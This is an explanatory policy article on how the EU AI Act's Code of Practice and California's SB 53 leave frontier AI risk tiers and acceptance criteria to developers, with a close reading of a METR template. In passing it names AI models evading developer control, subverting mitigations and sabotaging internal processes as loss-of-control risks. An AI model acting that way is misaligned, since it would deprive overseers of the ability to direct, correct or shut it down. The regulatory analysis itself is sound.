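# Company-defined risk tiers under frontier AI laws with a single threshold

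## How can a law have one threshold and still leave the risk tiers to companies?

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. The two main examples are the European Union's AI Act, whose chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. All of these laws mainly address rare but very large harms, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, a major cyberattack or a system that escapes its developer's control.

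Under these laws, a single threshold, based mostly on how much computing went into training a model, determines whether the duties apply. Above that threshold, the law leaves it to the company to rank models by danger. The company must write a safety framework, a document that sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks. In that framework, it defines its own risk tiers and decides how much risk it will accept. The law depends on these definitions even though no legislature wrote them, so it is unclear who is responsible for them.

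### Trigger, tier and acceptance criterion

People in this field use the word "threshold" for three different decisions. The trigger determines whether the law applies to a model or developer. The risk tier is a judgement about how dangerous a particular model is, expressed as a level on a scale and usually marked by something the model can do. The acceptance criterion determines whether the company may release the model or keep training it, given the tier it has reached and the safeguards around it.

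Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a tier called High (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, excerpts the framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). In biology and chemistry, a model enters this tier once it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Under a separate rule, the acceptance criterion, OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Neither rule uses training compute, which is all that most legal triggers measure.

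A model's status under the legal trigger does not determine its risk tier, and its tier does not determine whether a company will release it. A model may exceed the trigger but be in the lowest tier on every scale its developer uses. A small, efficiently trained model may be dangerous but stay under the trigger. Two companies may agree on a model's tier but disagree about whether to release it. Even good summaries confuse tiers with acceptance criteria. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that under the EU rules companies compare their risk estimates with predefined "risk acceptance criteria", but calls these "risk tiers" in the next sentence. Its main point is still correct. Companies choose the level of risk they will accept, but they must do so in advance so that they cannot raise it when a release date approaches.

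SB 53 leaves these choices to companies by requiring each large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework. A company that ignores its own rule therefore breaks the law, even though the state didn't write the rule. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, and only requires them to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

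The EU's AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, its term for large-scale harms that can stem from the most capable models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, sets out how to do this, and signatories commit in its Safety and Security chapter to defining tiers and acceptance criteria. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must still satisfy the Act by some other means. CSET wrote that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would treat adherence to the Code as compliance with the Act. The European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, says that only formal European standards carry that benefit, and the Commission has not yet requested any for these models. On that reading, the Code helps signatories show compliance but does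 not guarantee them protection.

### The two triggers

Both triggers count the arithmetic operations that go into training, in units that the field calls FLOP.

In the EU, a general-purpose model counts as one with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators judge with technical tools such as benchmarks, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Below that level, providers of general-purpose models have only transparency and copyright duties. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page.

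The provider can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. Along with its notification, it may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no such risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines limit which arguments count. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the case must rest on what the model can do. If the arguments fall short, the Commission rejects them and the duties apply.

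The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. It uses criteria in an annex to the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* page reproduces. The list begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of compute. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The EU therefore has discretion both to include models below the threshold and to exclude models above it.

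California's threshold is less flexible. The enacted text, archived as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a public collection of AI policy documents, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute.

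A revenue test then decides who must write a framework. Only a "large frontier developer" must, meaning one that together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A smaller company that trains a model above 10^26 operations still has to publish a basic transparency report, report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to write a framework or define risk tiers. SB 53 has a single threshold only in a loose sense, since it combines a compute test with a revenue test, and neither test measures danger. The definitions don't let a company argue for an exemption or let an official designate a model that falls below the thresholds.

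The EU apparently has not changed its compute threshold. The 2026 amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed other parts of the Act, but the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still gives 10^25 floating-point operations and marks no amendment in Article 51. That article requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A review of the compute threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that the Commission had not committed to one.

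California's figures also appear to stand as enacted. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explainer notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation. The final bill dropped that power. The yearly review covers the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which concern who is covered, but not the thresholds that companies write for themselves.

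California may stop letting companies set their own baseline standards. In November 2026, the Governor's announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented recommendations under which the state would set them instead, but these recommendations are not law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same 10^26 and $500 million tests as California's law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, shares its scope and definitions with the California and New York laws, according to Dunne (2026).

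### Two other ways to write such a law

Legislators had alternatives to company-defined tiers. Elsewhere in the AI Act, they fixed the tiers themselves. For AI systems, meaning finished products and uses as opposed to the models underneath, the Act bans some practices, regulates a high-risk class heavily, requires transparency from another class and leaves the rest alone. A company that sells software for screening job applicants cannot write its own definition of "high-risk". Another approach is to put the same duties on every covered model. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to any model above 10^26 FLOP that cost more than $100 million to produce, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts, and would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Critics said that a fixed line like this would catch routine work as the technology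 advanced and miss smaller models that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. New York's legislature went further in one respect, passing a version of RAISE in June 2025 that would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to a separate Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis. That would have written an acceptance criterion into the statute, whereas the laws now on the books let the company set its own.

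### How company policies became legal material

Company-defined risk tiers predate the laws. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and companies began publishing such policies that September. Under these policies, a developer names capabilities that would pose severe risk, tests its models for signs of them, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt if a model develops them. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. These commitments were voluntary, so a company could rewrite or drop its policy and face only criticism.

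Legislators then built on what already existed. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned an expert report, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach in June 2025. On 9 July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a transparency law on that model, in the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The EU's Code appeared the next day. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the California design in *Trust but Verify*. In their account, companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design the risk practices and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check the claims. They also think that rules written too early could entrench policies that do not work.

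SB 53 builds on existing company practice. In the bill's findings, the Legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks "as an industry best practice". It found that reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient across developers. It did not find that companies had set their danger levels in the wrong place, and it gave no agency the job of setting them.

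Legislators also had a political reason to leave the tiers to companies. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine frameworks, including six state bills, the EU Code and the Seoul commitments. Modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law, and the most demanding ones failed. Later bills dropped the shutdown requirement. California and New York both added and then removed mandatory outside evaluation, which survived only in Illinois. Nine frameworks are too few to prove that bills passed because they resembled company practice, particularly with a federal government hostile to state AI laws. Still, the pattern helps explain why legislators adopted the companies' document and let the companies keep writing it.

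### Six powers over a definition

Different parties can hold different powers over a risk tier. Lawyers often treat land ownership in this way, as a bundle of separate rights in which one person may live on a plot, another may cross it, and a third may forbid building there. For a risk tier, the powers are to write the definition, approve it if approval is required, interpret its vague words, apply it to an actual model, change it, and penalise a breach of it.

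The legal triggers are a useful first case because it is fairly easy to name who holds them. In the EU, the Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

| Power | What it means for a risk tier | Who holds it over the EU trigger | Who holds it over the California trigger |
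|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Choose the capability or test result that marks the tier | Parliament and Council | Legislature |
| Approve | Decide that the definition may take effect | Parliament and Council | Legislature and governor |
| Interpret | Settle what a phrase like "meaningful help" covers | Commission, through guidelines, and finally the courts | Attorney General when bringing a case, then the courts |
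| Apply | Decide whether a given model has reached the tier | The provider first; the Commission can overrule it or designate a model | The developer |
| Change | Move the line or reword it | Commission, under powers the Act delegates to it | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Penalise | Act against a breach | Commission, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million | Attorney General, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |

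New York's regulators can make rules that shape how the state's law works, while California relies on recommendations to the Legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

Public bodies hold almost all the powers over triggers listed in the table. The main exception is that California relies on developers to determine whether they are covered. Companies write their own risk tiers, but this does not automatically give them the other five powers. An Attorney General can still sue a company for crossing a line that the company set without the Attorney General's input.

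## What must a company's risk tiers contain under the EU code?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep each model and its physical infrastructure secure. It does not mention risk tiers. Companies take on the duty to write them by signing the Code.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. Companies that sign it can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that take another route. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted as independent experts, states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence"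 of compliance.

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list. Not every signatory has to write risk tiers, because the chapter matters only to providers of models with systemic risk. The expert chairs assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

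A company that has not signed the code can use other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 55 calls these "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. Meta, which has not signed, could in principle satisfy the Act without any tiers, for instance by estimating the probability and size of each harm directly. It would still have to show that it had assessed and mitigated the same systemic risks.

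### Which risks need tiers

Under the Code, a company identifies the systemic risks that its model poses, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds mitigations and goes through the cycle again. It uses its tiers when it decides on acceptability, but the number of risks it has identified determines how many sets of tiers it needs. Four "specified" risks are always included:

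- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk covers help with attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier for a non-expert to build.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

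The company must add any other systemic risks it finds when it considers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy and concentration of power.

Henry Papadatos noted in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that no company's framework fully covered all four specified risks when the Code appeared. Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Under the Code, companies still write their own tiers, but they must have tiers for all four risks.

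### What Measure 4.1 requires of a tier

Measure 4.1 contains the main rules on tiers. For each specified risk, a company must define "appropriate" tiers that meet three conditions.

Tiers must describe model capabilities. A company may also use propensities (a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways), risk estimates or other suitable metrics. A tier defined only by expected damage above €1 billion would not qualify, because it doesn't describe what a model in that tier could do.

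Tiers must also be measurable. The Code's glossary does not define this word, and Measure 4.1 does not prescribe a test, a pass mark or a degree of precision. At a minimum, the company presumably needs a way to tell whether a model has reached the tier. A tier defined as "solves 60% of the tasks in a named test" is clearly measurable, while "substantially dangerous in the wrong hands" would be hard to defend as measurable. Many real definitions fall between these two.

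Finally, the tiers must include at least one that the model has not reached. If a company's most capable model is already in the top tier for cyber offence, the company has to define a higher one.

The requirement that tiers be "appropriate" could rule out definitions that meet all three conditions but are far too lenient. In the glossary, "appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. The glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best methods at a given time. Companies therefore help set the standard by which others judge their tiers, although a widely accepted method must still suit its purpose and the Code requires the state of the art in several places. A company that defines its tiers much as its competitors do can readily argue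 that they are appropriate.

For risks other than the four the code specifies, a company may use other acceptance criteria if tiers do not suit the risk. For privacy, for example, limiting how often a model reveals personal data might make more sense than ranking models by their capabilities. This exception does not cover manipulation, which is one of the four specified risks, even if a company finds it hard to measure a model's ability to manipulate people.

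The company must then describe how it will use its tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justify why this method ensures that the risks are acceptable. The Code does not set an acceptable level of harm, so the company must set one and justify it. The glossary classes tiers as a type of acceptance criterion, which adds to the confusion between the two, but Measure 4.1 still requires both a scale and an explanation of how the company uses it to make decisions.

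### The safety margin and the decision to proceed

When a company compares a test result with a tier, it must include a safety margin that allows for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The evaluators may have failed to draw out everything it can do, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past. The mitigations may fail, for instance because users get around them or the model subverts them. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but the Code gives no minimum size.

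Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, the signatory must hold the model back, restrict access to it or withdraw it from the market, depending on the case. Before proceeding, it must also add mitigations and go through another full round of risk identification, analysis and judgement.

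A company may still release a model that has reached a higher tier, for instance if it decides that help with serious cyberattacks is acceptable as long as only vetted customers can get it. Measure 4.2 binds the company to its own judgement without prescribing what it should be.

Papadatos warns that the Code does not cover models used only inside a company, because the AI Act covers models that companies place on the EU market. This leaves a gap when a company keeps its strongest model in-house. For models the Code does cover, Measure 4.2 also applies during development and to the company's own use.

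### Mitigations, forecasts and reasons

Several other measures determine what a company has to write around its tiers.

Under Measure 1.1, the company's safety framework must contain the tiers, the reasons for them, and a "high-level description" of the safety and security mitigations the company would need at each tier. The company does not have to give outsiders such as governments any influence over its decision to proceed, but it must say whether they have any and, if so, through what process.

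The framework must also forecast when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on forecasts produced with other providers. The company must state the forecast's assumptions and uncertainties. The forecast is meant to help the company prepare, since better security for model weights can take a long time to build, and a company that expects to reach the next tier within a year needs to start before it gets there. The wording does not fit well when a company has defined only one tier and not yet reached it, because there is no "highest tier reached" to exceed. The sensible reading is that such a company must forecast when it will reach its first tier.

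Measure 3.4 requires companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but they can choose the format. One company might call a risk "moderate", another might call it unlikely but high in impact, and a third might give a percentage range and a range of damages in euros. The Code lists all three formats as examples. Because formats can vary, it is difficult to compare companies, even when they have tested similar models.

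A tier describes what a model can do, while the company's risk estimate describes how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Two models with the same cyber capabilities could pose very different risks if one is available to anybody and the other only to a few security firms. The company must consider the estimate when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the Code provides no formula for combining it with the tier.

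ACM Europe TPC, the European policy committee of a professional society for computing, proposed closing this gap in its comments on the second draft. It wanted companies to define the tiers by the likelihood and expected impact of each risk, as is common in other fields of risk management. The final text lets companies include such estimates in a tier, but only in addition to capabilities.

Under Measure 7.2, the Model Report that a company writes for the AI Office about a particular model must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also explain how the company made its decision and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the company must update the report. Naming the conditions may be the most useful of the writing duties, because it obliges a company to say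 in advance what would prove it wrong. For instance, a company might write that its argument depends on nobody finding a reliable way around its filters. If someone then published such a method, the company would have to revisit its decision.

### A cyber tier from METR's template

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the final Code. METR warns that the template may not fully comply and that its mitigations may be insufficient, and says companies are free to write different tiers. The template's tier for cyber offence is short enough to examine clause by clause.

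A model reaches the tier if it "could autonomously execute damaging cyberattacks". This describes a capability, as Measure 4.1 requires, so it doesn't matter whether the model has ever attacked anything or tends to do so. The word "autonomously" narrows the tier, excluding a model that would let a criminal group work ten times faster but would still need people at each step. METR suggests in a note that developers may want further tiers for this kind of help.

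A second clause requires that the attacks cost about as much as hiring human experts to carry them out, or less. This makes sense as a measure of danger, since an attack that costs far more with AI than with people adds little to the threat. It also means that an unchanged model could enter the tier because computing became cheaper.

METR then turns the description into a test. A model reaches the tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Evaluators must test an "elicited" model, meaning one they have tried to get the best possible performance from. This makes the tier measurable, but the test is not equivalent to the description because it doesn't measure the cost of an attack or the damage. METR acknowledges elsewhere in the template that benchmark scores do not map clearly onto real-world harm.

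The choice of 50% reliability also matters. If a model succeeds half the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries four times has a 94% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5⁴). In practice, attempts are not fully independent, and a failed attack may alert the defenders. But a company that chose 90% would let considerably more dangerous models fall below the tier, even though both figures are equally measurable.

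The company would then apply a safety margin, which it also chooses, so the same test result can lead to different tiers. Suppose a model manages six-hour tasks in testing. If the company thinks better elicitation could extend this by half, the adjusted figure is nine hours, and the company should treat the model as having reached the tier. With a margin of a quarter, the figure would be seven and a half hours, and the model would remain below the tier.

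Part of the template's justification for the tier is that automation could make sophisticated attacks more frequent and larger in scale, and overwhelm existing defences. The template then lists the mitigations. Before developing a model that reaches the tier, the company needs security at level SL3 on the research organisation RAND's scale, which should prevent most malicious attackers from stealing the model's weights. Before releasing the model to outside users, it must check the identity of anyone who wants the advanced cyber capabilities, monitor for criminal use, and make a "best-effort" attempt both to train the model to refuse harmful requests and to filter its outputs.

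"Best-effort" is a weaker standard than the one in METR's biological and chemical tier, which requires that filters work "robustly" and that thousands of hours of adversarial testing find no universal way around the safeguards. A company can make a tier stricter or looser by changing its mitigations while keeping the same capability threshold, so a comparison of two companies' tiers has to cover both thresholds and mitigations.

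The biological and chemical tier also shows how companies' definitions can depend on one another. METR's imaginary developer presumes that a model has reached this tier if it performs about as well on biological risk tests as three models whose developers had already taken precautions: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. This method is practical where direct evidence is scarce, but it carries over any mistake those three companies made. The tier excludes radiological weapons, because METR expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons, because a model can't supply the materials. A signatory that copied this tier would have to explain why covering only half of the specified risk was enough.

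METR's template suggests mitigations for harmful manipulation but leaves the tier's definition blank. The Code nevertheless requires every signatory to define a measurable tier for this risk. The blank is weak evidence that nobody can define such a tier, but it suggests that the Code imposed this requirement before adequate methods were available.

### A scale with only one line

The Code requires only one tier for each risk, provided that the model has not reached it. METR's cyber section has this form. A company does not need a series of levels like the numbered safety levels used in biology laboratories. If it identified only the four specified risks, it could comply with four tiers in total, each marking the point at which a model needs extra mitigations.

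A company with one well-chosen threshold and strong mitigations may manage a risk better than a company with many tiers that nobody can apply. But a single threshold gives little warning before a model crosses it. With several tiers, the company and the AI Office can track a model's progress through them and check whether the forecasts were right.

When a model reaches a company's tier, the company has to write another. METR notes that companies whose models have already reached its biological and chemical tier need a second, and it describes the obvious candidate, a model that could raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme. By August 2025, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each, as a precaution, treated a model as possibly having reached their version of the first tier. All three signed the Code, so writing another tier is part of ordinary compliance for companies at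 the frontier.

This weakens the argument, made by both Papadatos and CSET, that tiers bind companies in advance. The argument holds for a tier that a company defined before it built the model, but the company may define the next tier much later. The Code requires a company to have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market, so the company could define the new tier after seeing the test results, when it would know exactly how high to set the tier for the model to stay below it.

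The forecasts offer some protection. A company that has said it expects to pass its top tier within six months has little excuse for not preparing another, and a sudden change would look suspicious given that forecast. The company must also justify the new tier as appropriate. But Measure 4.1 sets no maximum distance between the model and the next tier. A company could technically meet the third condition with a capability so extreme that no model would have it for many years, though it would have to rely on the vagueness of "appropriate" to defend that choice.

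### How the drafters loosened the definition

The second draft of the Code, of December 2024, would have given companies less freedom by requiring them to define tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) explains that the drafters removed this phrase because it contradicted the flexibility that the same measure gave companies to define tiers in different ways. This was a reasonable way to fix the inconsistency, but it removed the common EU scale from the Code. The drafters could instead have kept the scale and reduced the flexibility.

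At the same stage, the drafters also made tiers mandatory only for selected risks, because stakeholders had said that tiers might not suit other risks. They limited forecasts to dangerous capabilities, because stakeholders had argued that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict.

The third draft was still stricter about the tiers themselves than the final Code of July 2025.

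| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of a tier | Capabilities, propensities, harmful outcomes or scenarios, expected harm, risk estimates, or a combination | Capabilities, with other metrics as optional additions |
| Tier that must exist | At least one at which the risk is unacceptable, particularly without mitigations | At least one that the model has not reached |
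| Outside reference point | Best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies, or AI Office guidance where available | None in Measure 4.1, though signatories must read the whole chapter in line with AI Office guidance |
| Mitigations for each tier | As much detail as the science allows, including known limitations | A high-level description |
| Safety margin | "Sufficiently wide", and quantitative where possible | "Appropriate for the systemic risk" |
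| Effect on the decision | The comparison with the criteria informs whether to proceed | The company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable |

The second row contains the most important change. Under the third draft, a company had to name a tier at which it considered the risk unacceptable, at least without adequate safeguards. Under the final Code, it has to name only the next tier that its model hasn't reached. The company might stop at that tier, but it could equally add a filter and continue. It must still explain how it decides what risk is acceptable, but it no longer has to include that limit as one of its tiers.

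METR's templates reflect the change. The earlier template, based on the third draft, grouped the four dangers under a heading that began "Known unacceptable risks". The August 2025 version calls that section "Risk tiers", although the phrase "unacceptable systemic risk tier" still appears in a few places later in the document.

The new focus on capabilities would also have ruled out one of the drafters' own examples. The third draft illustrated loss of control with a model that "sabotages the development and use of future models", which is a behavior. METR's later version refers to a model that *could* sabotage a company's critical internal processes. The newer wording lets a company act before any sabotage happens. But unless the company also measures propensity, this wording treats a model that has tried to sabotage its developer the same as one that could but shows no tendency to.

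The final Code gives companies more control over how they define their criteria, but it is stricter about what follows from an assessment, as the last row of the table shows. A signatory can no longer treat its own criteria as one consideration among others.

The reasons for these last changes are less clear. The drafters annotated the third draft measure by measure, but the final text has no such notes. In their accompanying statement, the chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without connecting either to the tiers. Two explanations are plausible, but both are guesses. The earlier argument that capabilities are easier to predict than outcomes may explain why capabilities became the basis of every tier. Pressure from companies and trade groups may also have contributed. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in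 the German parliament's lobby register, complained of provisions that were "overly complex, inflexible" or went beyond the AI Act.

### Does the Code give companies enough guidance?

A company trying to comply in good faith could fairly complain that the Code requires it to write tiers without explaining how. The Code contains no model tier, recommended test for any of the four risks or typical size for a safety margin. The third draft included two partial examples. One was a cyber tier for models that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at a competitive cost. It required security at RAND's level SL4 before a model reached that point, though the drafters admitted that such security did not yet exist. The final Code omits both examples, which the drafters had said were not endorsements.

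Papadatos argues that because companies define both their risk levels and what counts as acceptable, their practices will be less consistent than under standard thresholds. He wants future rules to set explicit limits, as aviation rules do. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight. But he concedes that regulators would struggle to set such limits for every AI risk now, because AI risk management is still immature.

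The drafters had reasons to resist demands for more detail. Earlier drafts included key performance indicators, specific measures a company could use to show that it had met a commitment. The drafters removed them from the third draft, explaining in several places that they were inflexible or "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could satisfy the indicator without reducing the risk. They also wanted the text to remain usable as the technology changed rapidly, and a list of approved tests from early 2025 would have become outdated.

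This is a good reason not to fix particular tests in the Code, but a less convincing reason to leave out any description of how much danger a tier should represent. A company can also game a measure it wrote itself, and more easily than one written by somebody else. The drafters could have described a level of harm in general terms, such as helping a non-expert cause mass casualties, and let companies choose how to test for it. Testing would still have been difficult, but companies would all have been trying to measure the same thing.

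In their statement, the Code's chairs asked the Commission to review the Code regularly, for example every two years, and asked the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops. Signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code coherently. If the taskforce agreed, for example, on what a measurable tier for manipulation looks like, companies would have guidance that neither the Code nor METR's template provides.

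## What must companies write under the California, New York and Illinois laws?

SB 53 requires much less of a company's risk tiers than the Code does. Under section 22757.12(a) of the enacted text, archived on AGORA, a large frontier developer must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects. One is the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Others include its mitigations, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, its response to serious incidents and the risks of using its models internally. New York and Illinois later adopted the same ten subjects in almost the same words.

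The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject. In the bill's findings, the Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Reporting is now mandatory, but the section does not standardise how companies define or measure danger.

### Thresholds are required, tiers are optional

Second, the developer must explain how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds".

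A company may therefore write several tiers for each danger, or a single threshold that separates dangerous models from the rest. The Code also accepts a single threshold, but only if the company's model has not yet reached it. SB 53 has no such condition, so a company whose models have all crossed its only biological threshold doesn't have to write another.

A framework probably needs at least one threshold, although a company might argue that it uses none and so has none to describe. The next subject on the list, how the company applies mitigations based on the results of its threshold assessments, makes little sense without thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, also explains the item on thresholds as covering "the capability thresholds the developer will use".

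SB 53 leaves out most of what the Code requires for a tier. A company doesn't have to make its thresholds measurable, justify them, add a safety margin or forecast when its models will reach them. For example, a company might write that it treats a model as dangerous if its safety team concludes that the model would substantially help somebody build a biological weapon, without naming a test or a score or explaining "substantially". This would probably satisfy California's thresholds item, because the company has defined a threshold and explained who assesses it, but it would be hard to defend as measurable under the Code.

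A framework that named the company's tests, the threshold scores and the safeguards each score triggers would tell outsiders far more than a vague one, but it would also expose the company to more legal risk. California's SB 53 requires each company to comply with its own framework, and specific commitments are easier to break than vague ones. The statute has no reward for precision to offset that risk.

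Companies may also redact parts of a published framework, including its thresholds, where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. One good reason to allow this is that a detailed biological test could help an attacker. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

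Outside standards could eventually make the thresholds more alike. The first of the ten subjects is how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. If a standards body published a common threshold for cyberattacks, each company would have to explain its approach to such standards, but it would not have to adopt the threshold.

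### What depends on the thresholds

Four of the other subjects depend on the thresholds, and the company's freedom to define them carries over into each.

The company must describe how it applies mitigations "based on the results" of its assessments, so a framework that described testing and safeguards without linking them would be incomplete. But the company doesn't have to list the safeguards for each threshold, as the Code requires for each tier, or have them ready before a model reaches that threshold.

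SB 53 comes closest to an acceptance criterion in the deployment review. The company must describe how it reviews its assessments and the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The statute doesn't define adequacy or forbid a release when the mitigations are inadequate. One company could write that it will never release a model above a certain threshold without a particular safeguard, and it would then have to keep to that rule. Another could write that its chief executive will weigh the risks against the benefits, and it would comply as long as the chief executive did so, whatever the decision. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a company must at least conclude that the risks are acceptable before it goes ahead.

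The framework must cover how the company uses third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of its mitigations. When the company releases a model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", which could be zero. Outside assessors who do take part would normally test a model against the company's thresholds, and the section does not require anyone to ask them whether those thresholds are well chosen.

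SB 53 is more demanding about internal use. A company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, but its framework must also cover the risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must send a summary of any assessment of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. For companies under California's law, these requirements partly fill the gap that Papadatos identified in the EU rules, which concern models on the market. The public doesn't see the summaries, because the statute exempts them from the state's public records law. The statute requires a review when a company uses a model "extensively" internally but doesn't define the word, so the company has some room to decide when a review is needed.

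### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California did fix one important definition. Every threshold in the framework has to relate to catastrophic risk, and the Legislature wrote the meaning of that term itself. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

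- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from the model's combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The committee notes that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

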